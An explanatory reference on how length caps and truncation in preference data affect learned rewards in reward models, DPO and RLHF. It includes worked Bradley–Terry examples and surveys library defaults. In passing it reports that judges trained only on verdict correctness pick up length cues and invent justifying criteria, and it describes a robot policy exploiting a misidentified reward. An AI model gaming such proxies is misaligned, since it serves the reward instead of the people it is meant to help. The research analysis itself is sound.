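# How Filtering Preference Data by Length Changes Learned Rewards

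## How a reward is learned from pairs of answers

A reward model is a language model adapted to score answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how much people would like that answer. Developers train it on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person (or another language model) preferred. The preferred answer is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers then use the reward model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a second language model, called the policy, learns to write answers that score highly.

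Reward models are often trained on only some of the pairs that people labeled. Suppose a team uses TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library. Long texts take up a lot of memory because, as the TRL guide *reducing memory* explains, the software pads every text in a batch to the length of the longest. The team therefore keeps the default length cap given in Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* documentation, which is 1,024 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text). The software drops any pair in which either text exceeds the cap. Later, the team uses the reward model to score answers of 4,000 tokens. The team can't tell from the scores that the model was trained on no answers of that length. How accurate the scores are depends on what the model learned from the remaining pairs and how far that carries over to longer answers.

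### The Bradley–Terry model

Annotators compare answers; they do not usually write down rewards. To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that also serves to rank sports teams. Each competitor has a positive strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. If each strength is written as *e* raised to a score *r*, the rule becomes

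P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the recorded outcome:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it.

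If the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the implied probability that A wins is σ(0.8), or about 0.69. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.31 ≈ 1.17, and the correction is also larger, because the slope of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.69 in size rather than 0.31. If the annotator chose A and the gap were 2, the loss would be only 0.13 and training would do little to widen the gap further.

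If 100 people judge the same two answers and 69 prefer A, the average loss is lowest when the reward gap is log(69/31), which is again 0.8. The reward gap is thus the log-odds that a person prefers A. It is 0 for an even split, about 1.1 when people prefer A three to one, and about 2.2 at nine to one. A filter that changes the proportion of wins among comparable pairs also changes the gap that fits them best.

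In practice nobody collects a hundred judgments per pair. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modeling with the public chatbot arenas, where 130 language models were compared 1.7 million times, an average of more than 26,000 comparisons per model. In a typical preference dataset, each answer is compared only once, with one other answer, so there are half as many comparisons as answers. That is far too little data to estimate a separate score for every answer, so the reward model has to rely on features that answers share, such as length. Removing some pairs can therefore change the scores of answers that were never at risk of removal.

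The model also rests on assumptions about the annotators. Sun and colleagues describe a version in which every answer has a fixed utility for its prompt, each annotator adds a personal bias to that utility, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. A Gaussian distribution instead gives Thurstone's older model, which has a slightly different curve, but real annotators may not fit either model.

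### What the pairs leave open

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves the gap at 0.8 and the loss at 0.37. The same holds if the added amount differs from prompt to prompt, since both answers in a pair share one prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. The pairs give no basis for concluding that an answer scoring 1.2 on a cooking question is better or worse than one scoring 0.4 on a tax question. Hugging Face offers an optional loss term that pulls the sum of each pair's scores toward zero, which centers the scores but adds no information about what people like.

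The implied probabilities stay the same only if the amount added to the reward is the same for both answers to a prompt. Adding 0.001 for every token of the answer, for example, raises the reward of a 900-token answer by 0.6 relative to a 300-token one, which changes the probabilities. The length slope is the change in reward per added unit of length with other features held fixed. The pairs provide information about this slope if some of them contain two answers of different lengths.

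### A classifier, a judge and an implicit reward

Developers have three common ways of computing *r*, and a length cap does not touch them all alike.

The usual reward model is a classifier. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, developers add a linear head, a small set of weights that turns the model's internal state into one number, to a language model. They read that number at the last token of the answer, because only that position has the whole answer before it. The loss doesn't include the outputs at earlier positions, which are nearly useless. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trained seven standard reward models of different sizes. They ranked 84 to 94% of test pairs correctly at the last token, but only 48 to 60% when read halfway through each answer, where chance is 50%.

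A generative judge writes its verdict as text. In the simplest form, a language model reads the prompt and both answers and predicts a label, "A" or "B"; *GRAM* (2025) uses the probability of that label as a score between 0 and 1. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate judge in *RightDiff*. It first lists the differences between the two answers, then turns the ones that matter into a rubric, checks both answers against it and names a winner. Its training demonstrations treat length as irrelevant unless the prompt asks for a particular length. Chen and colleagues designed it this way because a judge rewarded only for correct verdicts tends to pick up cues such as length and then produce plausible criteria to justify them. Their larger judge averaged 81.1% over two benchmarks, against 79.1% for the best classifier they compared it with. The classifier scored higher on RewardBench,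 but the judge had a larger lead on RM-Bench, which penalizes models that style can sway. Because such a judge reads both answers at once, a limit on input length leaves each answer about half the space it would have if scored alone.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It trains the policy on the preference pairs directly, and the reward is implicit in how far the policy has moved from a fixed reference model, normally its own starting point:

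r(x, y) = β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy assigns to the answer, π_ref(y|x) the probability under the reference model, and β a positive constant. If β is 0.1 and the chosen answer has a log-probability of −180 under the policy and −192 under the reference model, its reward is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2. If the rejected answer's log-probabilities are −204 and −208, its reward is 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and the loss is again 0.37. But the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so every token contributes a term to the reward, whereas the classifier produces a single number at the end.

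Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained classifiers and implicit rewards on identical data with an identical loss, starting from the same six language models. The implicit rewards did worse than the classifiers when the researchers paraphrased or translated the test answers, and about as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Their explanation is that the implicit reward depends heavily on particular tokens, so raising it for one answer may not raise it for another that says the same thing in different words. They also found evidence against another explanation, that DPO is at a disadvantage because its model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. On a task of recognizing closed routes through a graph that visit every point once, the implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time, although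 the underlying model could not produce a single correct route. How a reward is computed therefore affects how it generalizes, and a result about length filtering in classifiers may not hold for DPO.

### Training a policy against the reward

Given a reward model, developers train the policy to maximize

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have drifted from those of its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first of these is a worry about exactly the situation of the team with the 4,000-token answers.

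The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

Solving the formula for *r* gives the DPO reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels within every pair. The size of a reward gap matters because training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.5, gaps of 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 all rank A above B, but they multiply those odds by about 2.2, 5 and 25.

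Sun and colleagues argue instead that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, because its purpose is to find the good ones, so any transformation that preserves the order will do. This is correct for some uses, such as best-of-N sampling, where a system generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. It is wrong for policies that learn in many small steps from scores on their own answers. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that such learning is slow whenever the reward gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write, however accurately it ranks them. To test an extreme case, they used an existing reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences and shrank the gaps between its scores without changing any ranking. A policy trained on this perfectly accurate reward improved more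 slowly than policies trained on ordinary reward models, the best of which ranked only 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly. Accuracy still matters in the long run, because the true quality of a policy's answers eventually stalls or falls if the reward is inaccurate.

Gap sizes can still matter when a training method rescales the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Chen and colleagues used to train their judge, samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. This removes the overall scale but keeps the relative spacing. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 become −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2 become −0.76, −0.65 and 1.41, so the policy now learns to avoid the middle answer, which it previously learned neither to favor nor to avoid. A length filter could therefore change the policy without changing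 any ranking, if it widened some gaps more than others.

### Calibration, support and retention

*Calibration* measures whether the gaps are the right size, which accuracy does not. It is the agreement between the preference probabilities that a reward model implies and the rates at which people actually prefer those answers. For example, if a model is calibrated, people prefer the higher-scoring answer in about 69% of pairs with a gap of 0.8. Doubling every reward would make the model overconfident by raising the implied probability for those pairs to 83%, but its accuracy would stay the same.

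*Support* is the range of prompts and answers that have some chance of appearing in the training data. Under a strict cap of 1,024 tokens, a 4,000-token answer lies outside it. Much milder mismatches with the training data also reduce a reward model's accuracy. For their experiments on teaching, Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on answers that other models wrote. It ranked 76% of pairs of such answers correctly, but only 59% of pairs that the policy had written.

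*Retention probability* is the chance that a pair survives filtering. Under the strict cap, it is 1 for a pair whose answers are 300 and 700 tokens long, including the prompt, and 0 for a pair at 300 and 1,300. If the team discarded a random half of its overlong pairs, the second pair's retention probability would be one half, and long answers would be scarce in training but still within the support of the training distribution.

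All of this is separate from *length bias*, a reward model's preference for longer (or shorter) answers beyond what their quality warrants. A positive length slope does not prove length bias, because a longer answer may be more informative, as Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *A Long Way to Go*.

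## How long examples are removed or shortened

Preference pairs can be removed or shortened because of their length at several stages. Developers may reject a long prompt before any model answers it, cut off an answer during generation, or delete a finished pair just before training. Annotators may skip a comparison that would take too long to read. Each of these produces a different sample, and in some cases the label affects what remains. Selection is label-dependent if two pairs with identical texts but opposite labels have different chances of being kept.

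### Why developers limit length

Long examples are usually removed or shortened because padding wastes memory and computation. VeOmni's *Usage of dyn_bsz*, a guide to a training library, gives an example of four texts with 4, 2, 3 and 1 tokens. Padded to the length of the longest, they occupy 16 positions. Six of these are empty, but the model still uses memory and computation on them. Lengths can vary much more in real batches. Hugging Face's reward trainer puts eight pairs, or sixteen texts, in a batch by default. If fifteen of them have 300 tokens and one has 4,000, padding them all to 4,000 takes 64,000 positions for 8,500 tokens of text. If the last text also had 300 tokens, the batch would need only 4,800 positions.

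According to Hugging Face's *Reducing Memory Usage*, a length cap that is too low keeps many tokens out of training, while one that is too high may cause the run to exhaust its memory. Hugging Face supplies a tool that plots the lengths in a dataset, so a team can see how much a given cap would remove before imposing it.

Some of this memory use is avoidable. Padding-free batching joins the texts in a batch into one sequence, leaving no empty positions. Hugging Face offers it for DPO, but the documented settings for its reward trainer don't include it. Axolotl, another open-source training library, can split one long text across several graphics processors, according to its *Config Reference*. These techniques weaken the memory argument for removing or shortening long examples but don't eliminate it, because a 4,000-token answer still takes more memory to process than a 300-token one.

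Another reason to drop long examples is that cutting them leaves broken text. A special token normally marks the end of an answer, and a cut removes it. Someone fine-tuning a Qwen model raised this problem in the GitHub discussion *eos token is truncated when max_length is shorter than the total input*, and the reply called it safest to remove whole messages so that no incomplete ones remain. Reward models have an additional problem, because developers read a classifier's score at the last token, which may fall in the middle of a sentence in a cut answer. With models that also process images, a cut can delete part of an image and cause an error during training, so Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation recommends switching the cap off for them. Dropping avoids these problems because the remaining pairs are complete, and each label still refers to the texts that the annotator read.

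### Dropping the pair

Hugging Face's reward trainer drops examples that exceed a 1,024-token limit, and the prompt counts toward that limit twice, once with each answer. Developers can raise the limit or switch it off. The *reward config* in EasyDeL, another library, has the same rule and the same default. Axolotl's general default is stricter, at 512 tokens. Its users can choose whether the software drops an overlong example, shortens it or stops with an error, and by default it drops the example. A comment beside the length setting advises staying below 2,048 tokens, saying that most models can process no more than that. That advice was sound for an earlier generation of models, but the 512-token default remains.

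Because one long text removes the whole pair, the share of pairs lost is usually higher than the share of texts over the cap. Suppose 20% of texts are too long. If the two lengths in a pair are unrelated, a pair survives with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the filter removes 36% of pairs. If long texts are always paired with each other, it removes only 20%. Most datasets probably lie between these figures, because when a prompt calls for a long answer, both answers tend to be long.

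Six invented pairs show what happens under a cap of 1,024 tokens. The lengths of the answers don't include the prompt.

| Pair | Prompt | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Dropping | Cutting, start kept | Cutting, end kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 260 | 140 | Pair stays | No change | No change |
| 2 | 50 | 250 | 850 | Pair stays | No change | No change |
| 3 | 60 | 1,240 | 440 | Pair goes | Chosen answer loses its last 276 tokens | Chosen text loses the prompt and the first 216 tokens of the answer |
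| 4 | 60 | 440 | 1,240 | Pair goes | Rejected answer loses its last 276 tokens | Rejected text loses the prompt and the first 216 tokens of the answer |
| 5 | 100 | 1,900 | 1,500 | Pair goes | Answers lose their last 976 and 576 tokens | Both texts lose the prompt, and the answers lose their first 876 and 476 tokens |
| 6 | 1,100 | 80 | 120 | Pair goes | Both answers vanish, with the last 76 tokens of the prompt | Answers stay whole, but the prompt loses its first 156 and 196 tokens |

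Dropping every pair that has a text over the cap leaves only pairs 1 and 2. Six of the twelve texts exceed the cap, but dropping removes eight, because pairs 3 and 4 each also contain a 500-token text. Axolotl's default cap of 512 tokens would leave only pair 1, while a cap of 2,048 would keep all six pairs.

The probability of keeping a pair depends only on its two texts, not on the label. Pairs 3 and 4 have the same lengths and opposite outcomes, and the rule removes both. The remaining pairs may still be unrepresentative. If a team checked only the length of the chosen text, the selection would become label-dependent. Pair 4, in which the long answer lost, would stay in the data, while pair 3, in which the long answer won, would be removed. A team could do this by accident, for instance by cleaning the chosen answers for ordinary fine-tuning and then building its preference pairs from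 the cleaned list.

Developers can also keep an example in the batch but remove its influence. NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* describes a multiplier on each example's loss, which developers set to 0 for invalid examples. If a team did this to overlong preference pairs, the learned reward would be the same as if it had dropped them, but the pairs would still be counted in the dataset.

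### Cutting the text

Hugging Face's DPO trainer also has a default limit of 1,024 tokens for prompt and answer together, but it truncates longer texts and keeps the pair. A team that ran both trainers on the same file with default settings would therefore train its classifier on two of the six invented pairs and its DPO model on all six.

By default, the trainer keeps the start of each text. In pairs 3 and 4, this deletes the end of the long answer and leaves the short one whole. In pair 6, it deletes both answers, leaving two copies of the same unfinished prompt, one of which is labeled as better. Any reward function gives identical texts the same reward, so pair 6 contributes nothing, although it still counts as a training example.

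The alternative is to keep the end of the text. This preserves the answers in pair 6, but it removes the question from pairs 3, 4 and 5. It also leaves the two answers in a pair with different prompts, even though the Bradley–Terry loss is meant to compare two answers to the same prompt. In pair 3, the short answer still has its prompt and the long one doesn't. In pair 6, the chosen answer follows the last 944 tokens of the prompt and the rejected answer follows the last 904.

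Keeping the end could also erase short examples. A user, jdebaer, reported in *keep_end can cause NaNs in output logs* that version 0.16.0 of TRL truncated examples after padding them. If a batch is padded on the right to 1,500 positions, the last 1,024 begin at position 477, so a text of 400 tokens is cut entirely and only padding is left. According to the current documentation, developers who write their own batching code should truncate before padding.

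In March 2026, TRL developer albertvillanova proposed in *Remove truncation_mode from DPO* (2026) to remove the choice between keeping the start and keeping the end of an overlong example, and always keep the start. His colleague Quentin Gallouédec found that keeping the end was rare in other libraries. torchtune offered it, but not as the default. LLaMA-Factory mostly kept the start. OpenRLHF had no such option, and after a cut it replaced the last token with the end marker, so a cut-off answer looked finished. Axolotl dropped overlong pairs. Gallouédec thought dropping made more sense than cutting and wanted to leave room for it as a future option in the DPO trainer, so the developers closed the proposal without adopting it and kept the setting. Hugging Face has since deprecated keeping the end, scheduled its removal for version 2.0.0, and now supports only keeping the start when examples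 are cut.

Software from Cerebras, a maker of AI hardware, uses a more elaborate procedure for fine-tuning data, where each example has a single answer. It shortens the prompt first, then cuts the end of the answer if the text is still too long, and skips the example if it still doesn't fit. This makes sense when the model should learn to write the answer. But if the procedure were applied separately to the two texts of a preference pair, the longer answer would often be left with less of the prompt. Keeping only the end of each text causes the same inconsistency.

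Truncating long answers keeps every pair, so the label cannot affect which pairs remain. But the annotator chose the label after reading the full texts. If the annotator of pair 3 preferred the long answer because of a worked example in its last 200 tokens, and truncation removes that example, the reward model is trained on the preference without seeing the reason for it.

### Limits on the prompt

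A combined cap limits the prompt indirectly. If the cap is 1,024 tokens, a 900-token prompt leaves only 124 for the answer. Some libraries also limit the prompt separately. EasyDeL does this for ORPO, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs, as DPO does, but without a reference model. By default, the prompt can use up to 512 of the 1,024 tokens. Axolotl has an optional prompt limit for reinforcement learning. The data loader in verl, a reinforcement learning library, filters out prompts above a maximum length, so the policy is never trained on them.

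Hugging Face has removed the separate length limits for prompts and answers from its DPO trainer and tells users to filter or shorten long ones before training. Teams that still want a prompt limit must now set it in their own data preparation scripts, so it won't appear in the training configuration.

A limit on prompt length alone removes whole kinds of task, such as summarizing a report, finding a fault in a long program, or answering a question about a contract. It also removes long conversations, because the earlier turns are part of the prompt. It cannot favor the winner or the loser of a pair, since both answers share the prompt. The answers to long prompts may be quite short, as in pair 6, and a chart of answer lengths would then not show that anything was missing.

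For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues filtered out prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens and limited answers to about 1,000 (*Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, 2022). The models could process about 2,000 tokens in all, so any remaining prompt had room for a full-length answer.

### Caps on generation

The limit on InstructGPT's answers was a cap on generation, which stops a model after a fixed number of tokens even if it has not finished. If developers impose such a cap while collecting answers for comparison, annotators judge the same cut-off text that the reward model is later trained on. The label therefore applies to that text, which is an advantage over cutting an answer after someone has judged it in full.

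The cap applies before the annotator chooses a winner, so it cannot depend on the label, but it can affect which answer wins. Suppose a model needs 1,400 tokens to work through a tax problem and the cap is 1,000. The annotator may prefer a 300-token answer that gives a rough estimate, because the careful one stops before it reaches a figure. That preference is real, but the careful answer might have won if the model had finished it. Developers can avoid such labels by discarding unfinished answers before labeling, but they then lose every answer that needed more tokens than the cap allows.

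Generation caps in policy training are now often far higher than the length limits in reward-model training. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* gives a cap of 20,480 tokens for reproducing DAPO, a reinforcement-learning method for reasoning models. An example in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, based on the Open-R1 recipe for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, allows 32,768. These caps are 20 and 32 times the reward trainer's default limit. Recipes like these usually score answers with fixed rules, such as whether the final result is correct, so the gap does no harm. It would matter if a team scored the same answers with a reward model trained under the default limit.

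The DAPO settings also include a filter, which acts on the policy's own answers during reinforcement learning and leaves the preference data unchanged. It excludes answers that reach the cap from the loss, so the policy learns nothing directly from them. A separate penalty on answers that come within 4,096 tokens of the cap trains the policy to avoid that range.

### Skipped comparisons

People filter by length too. Two answers of 4,000 tokens each total roughly 6,000 words and take about 25 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Two answers of 300 tokens each take about two minutes. If a labeling company pays per comparison and allows skipping, annotators have a good reason to skip the long ones. Visitors to a public chatbot arena can leave without voting. A dataset that contains only completed judgments doesn't show which comparisons people skipped or abandoned.

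Some annotators may skip a pair as soon as they see how long the texts are. This resembles dropping with a soft cap, since long pairs become scarcer but some remain. The skip doesn't depend on which text the annotator prefers, because they haven't formed an opinion yet.

When annotators skip a comparison partway through, whether they skip can depend on which answer they would have preferred (label-dependent selection). An annotator can often reject a long answer after one bad paragraph, but may have to read to the end to find that it is better than a short one. Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, and 60 would prefer the long one if they read everything. If 30 of those 60 give up, and only 5 of the other 40 do, the dataset records 30 votes for the long answer and 35 for the short one. The long answer's share falls from 60% to 46%. Later checks on text length cannot detect this,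 because the missing votes concern the same texts as the recorded ones.

How often annotators skip long comparisons will depend on the interface and the pay. A team could measure this by logging every comparison it offers annotators, along with the lengths of both answers and the time before any skip. Forbidding skips would not fully solve the problem, since an annotator who must give a verdict can still skim.

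### Length windows

The limits so far all save memory, money or time, but developers sometimes restrict length to improve the judgments themselves. The best-known case is OpenAI's early summarization paper, *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). It used Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries, and kept only those with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens to reduce the effect of length on judgments of quality. This window and several other filters reduced about 3 million posts to 123,169.

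The researchers applied the window to summaries written by the posts' authors, before annotators compared anything, so it was not label-dependent. It still affected the comparisons, because the researchers first trained their models to imitate the remaining summaries, which taught the models to write summaries of about that length. A window of this kind excludes one-line summaries as well as long ones, while a cap excludes only long ones.

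Length still had an influence after filtering. Within the narrow range that remained, the models trained on human feedback learned to write longer summaries than the reference ones. When Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, people preferred the models' summaries to the reference summaries about 5 percentage points less often, though they still preferred those of the 6.7-billion-parameter model about 65% of the time.

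## What dropping pairs does to the fitted reward

A filter changes the learned reward if it changes how often A beats B among the remaining comparisons. A short calculation gives the size of the change.

### The retention formula

Suppose many people compare answers A and B, and A wins with probability p. Let ρA be the retention probability of a comparison that A won, and ρB that of a comparison that B won. Out of every 100 comparisons, 100 · p · ρA wins for A and 100 · (1 − p) · ρB wins for B remain. The odds that A won a surviving comparison are therefore

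[p / (1 − p)] × (ρA / ρB).

In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) is the reward gap r(A) − r(B). Taking logarithms gives the retention formula:

log-odds that A beats B among surviving pairs = r(A) − r(B) + log(ρA/ρB).

The derivation for preference pairs is original to this reference. Fithian and Hastie (2014), in *Local case-control sampling*, took the same steps for ordinary logistic regression and pointed out that the added term may vary between inputs. Their algebra carries over because training a reward model is a form of logistic regression.

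We can check this with the earlier example of annotators who abandon long comparisons. There, ρA is 30/60 = 0.5 for the long answer and ρB is 35/40 = 0.875 for the short one. The true gap is log(60/40) = 0.41, and the added term is log(0.5/0.875) = −0.56. Their sum is −0.15, which equals log(30/35), the log of the ratio of recorded votes.

A developer who trains on the surviving pairs wants r(A) − r(B) but fits the whole right-hand side of the formula. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, analyzed selection in linear regression in the same way. Selection creates an extra term that the regression omits, so the regression attributes that term's effect to any variable related to it. For example, if having children influences whether a woman takes a job but not the wage she could earn, children can still appear to affect wages in a sample of working women. Length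 can likewise appear to affect reward when it has only affected which comparisons survived.

Whether dropping pairs does harm depends first on whether the added term is zero. If it is zero, harm depends on whether the model can represent the true reward and whether anyone uses the model to score answers that the filter excluded.

### Filters that ignore the label

A length cap that checks both answers keeps or drops a pair regardless of which answer won, so ρA and ρB are equal, their ratio is 1, and the added term is log 1 = 0. The same holds for a rule that keeps a random half of the overlong pairs. These filters leave fewer of some comparisons, but A still beats B at the same rate in those that remain. A correctly specified model (one that can represent the true reward) will therefore learn the right reward gaps if it has enough data.

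Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, reached this conclusion for logistic regression. In a simulation with 1,000 points from a logistic curve, she kept points with large values of x more often than points with small ones, and the fitted curve stayed the same. In a standard dataset about adults, she then made people under 30 nine times as likely to be selected as older people. Logistic regression did worse with the biased sample, but the gap shrank as the training set grew. Naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class, got worse with more of the biased data.

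Zadrozny's argument requires that the model's inputs include everything that affects selection and that every input have some chance of being selected. A length cap meets the first condition because length is a property of the texts the reward model reads. A strict cap violates the second because it excludes every overlong answer. The guarantee therefore covers only answers that could appear in the filtered data.

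In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that the training loss for the Bradley–Terry model equals a constant plus a weighted average of errors. The error for each pair is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true preference probability and the model's, and the weight is how often that pair appears in the data. A filter that ignores the label changes only the weights. If the model can match every true probability, it can bring every error to zero at once, whatever the weights are. But a pair with a weight of zero adds nothing to the loss, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the model will match the true probability for that pair.

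If the model is correctly specified and the sample is large, developers don't need to give extra weight to the long pairs that are left. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that ordinary unweighted fitting is already optimal in this case. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended the result to finite samples and to all possible methods, showing that none can beat the unweighted fit by more than a constant factor.

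Filtering does cost precision. Ge and colleagues showed that the excess loss on the target population is proportional to

Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹) / n,

where n is the number of training examples, Tr is the trace of a matrix (the sum of its diagonal), and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information in the training and target populations. Fisher information measures how much a typical example reveals about the model's parameters. Suppose the only parameter is a length slope, reward gaps are small, and lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 4,000 tokens. The information in a pair is then proportional to the squared difference between its two lengths. A cap at 1,000 tokens reduces the average squared difference by a factor of 16, so the excess loss is 16 times as large for the same number of pairs. If the two lengths in a pair are unrelated, only one pair in 16 survives, and the excess loss is 256 times as large.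 Collecting more short pairs would make up for this, provided that the model is correctly specified.

### Models that are too simple or must extrapolate

A filter that ignores the label can still badly distort the fitted reward if the reward model is too simple. Suppose an answer of u thousand tokens has a true reward of 2u − 0.5u², other things being equal. The reward rises to 2 at 2,000 tokens and falls back to 0 at 4,000. Suppose also that lengths are spread evenly and that the reward model can fit only a straight line.

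For lengths between 0 and L, the least-squares line through u² has a slope of L, so the line through the true reward has a slope of 2 − 0.5L. That slope is 0 if the data include answers of up to 4,000 tokens (L = 4), and 1.5 if a cap removes everything above 1,000 tokens (L = 1). Fitting the Bradley–Terry loss to random pairs of these answers gives almost exactly the same slopes.

The table shows how likely answers of various lengths are to beat a 1,000-token answer.

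| Length in tokens | True probability | Line fitted to all lengths | Line fitted under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 35% | 50% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 62% | 50% | 82% |
| 3,000 | 50% | 50% | 95% |
| 4,000 | 18% | 50% | 99% |

For the 4,000-token answer, the capped line implies a reward gap of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, and σ(4.5) is 99%. The true gap is 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and σ(−1.5) is 18%. The line fitted to all lengths is also wrong, since it gives every length the same reward, but its error for this answer is less than half as large.

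The fit looks excellent under the cap. The true reward rises with length up to 1,000 tokens, so the line ranks every surviving pair correctly. Its predicted probabilities are off by at most about 3 percentage points. More pairs of the same kind would not change the slope.

In this example, the retention formula's added term is zero for every surviving pair. The slope changes because filtering changes the weights in Pukdee and colleagues' average. A straight line cannot match all the true probabilities, so the fitted line is a compromise that gives more weight to common pairs than to rare ones. Once the cap removes the long answers, errors on them no longer affect the fit.

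Winship and Mare (1992) explain in *Models for Sample Selection Bias* that a social science study of income can leave out highly educated people and still estimate the effect of schooling correctly for everyone else, if schooling has a constant linear effect throughout its range. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, give the general result for least squares. The distribution of inputs doesn't affect the best coefficients if the linear model is correct, but it can if the model is misspecified. In that case, Shimodaira instead recommends weighting each example by how common its input is in the target population relative to the training data, which is the best choice in large samples. Reweighting the surviving pairs applies this idea.

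Researchers disagree about how often models are too simple. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models have so many parameters that they can represent almost any true relationship. Fithian and Hastie think misspecification is everywhere. They point out that a model with 1,000 features would need 500,500 more terms to include all the quadratic ones, and would still lack the cubic ones. Within the cap, Ge and colleagues' view is plausible for reward models built on large language models, because a network could easily learn a curve there instead of a line.

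A more flexible model helps much less beyond the cap. A large network could fit the surviving pairs equally well with a reward that keeps rising after 1,000 tokens, levels off or falls. Ge and colleagues' main theorem excludes this situation because it assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. In the example, a model with both u and u² as features would recover the whole curve from enough answers of up to 1,000 tokens. It would succeed because the same quadratic formula happens to hold on both sides of the cap, which a developer who has seen only short answers can't check.

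Experiments with simulated robots show that a reward can rank test pairs accurately and still extrapolate badly. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained Bradley–Terry rewards on 52,326 comparisons of robot movements for each of three tasks, then trained policies on those rewards. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth. The learned reward ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. In a task of scratching an itch, test accuracy was 92.8%, but the success rate was 1% with the learned reward and 97% with the true one.

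The feeding reward failed because of a gap in its data. Most training movements approached the patient from the front, where moving the spoon further back also brings it closer to the mouth. The reward model learned to favor positions further back, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. A length cap creates the same ambiguity, because "longer is better" and the true curve rank all the short answers identically. But Tien and colleagues' models had no language pretraining, and a reward model that starts from a language model may have some useful knowledge of long texts. The experiments show that a reward model can have high test accuracy and still be useless outside the training range, but they don't measure how common this is for text.

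### Filters that depend on the label

Suppose the filter keeps half of the pairs whose winning answer is over the cap and all of the pairs whose winner is shorter. If A is long and B is short, then ρA = 0.5 and ρB = 1, and the added term is log 0.5 = −0.69. If both answers are long, both retention probabilities are 0.5 and the term is zero. Fitting the reward to the remaining pairs therefore lowers every long answer's reward by log 2, or 0.69, relative to every short one, and leaves all other gaps unchanged.

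If 200 votes split evenly between a long and a short answer of equal quality, and filtering removes half of the long answer's 100 votes, the long answer wins only 50 of the 150 recorded comparisons, or one in three. Under the same filtering, a long answer that people prefer two to one over a short one would appear tied with it. More data or a more flexible model would not help, because the model would only fit the wrong proportions more exactly.

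The data would also show no sign of a poor fit. Pukdee and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce a set of preferences exactly if the odds that A beats B can be written as h(A)/h(B), where h is positive and depends only on the answer and its prompt. The odds in this example have that form, with h equal to e^r for short answers and e^r/2 for long ones, so the surviving pairs look just like pairs from people who mildly dislike long answers.

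Some filters leave preferences that no reward can reproduce. Suppose a filter removes half of the comparisons won by an answer more than 500 tokens longer than its rival. Three answers of 300, 700 and 1,100 tokens are equally good, and people compare each pair 100 times. After filtering, the 700-token answer still ties with both others at 50 votes each, but the shortest answer beats the longest 50 votes to 25. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers scores of about 0.2, 0 and −0.2. This fit implies that the 300-token answer beats the 700-token one 55% of the time, although the filter removed none of the votes between those two.

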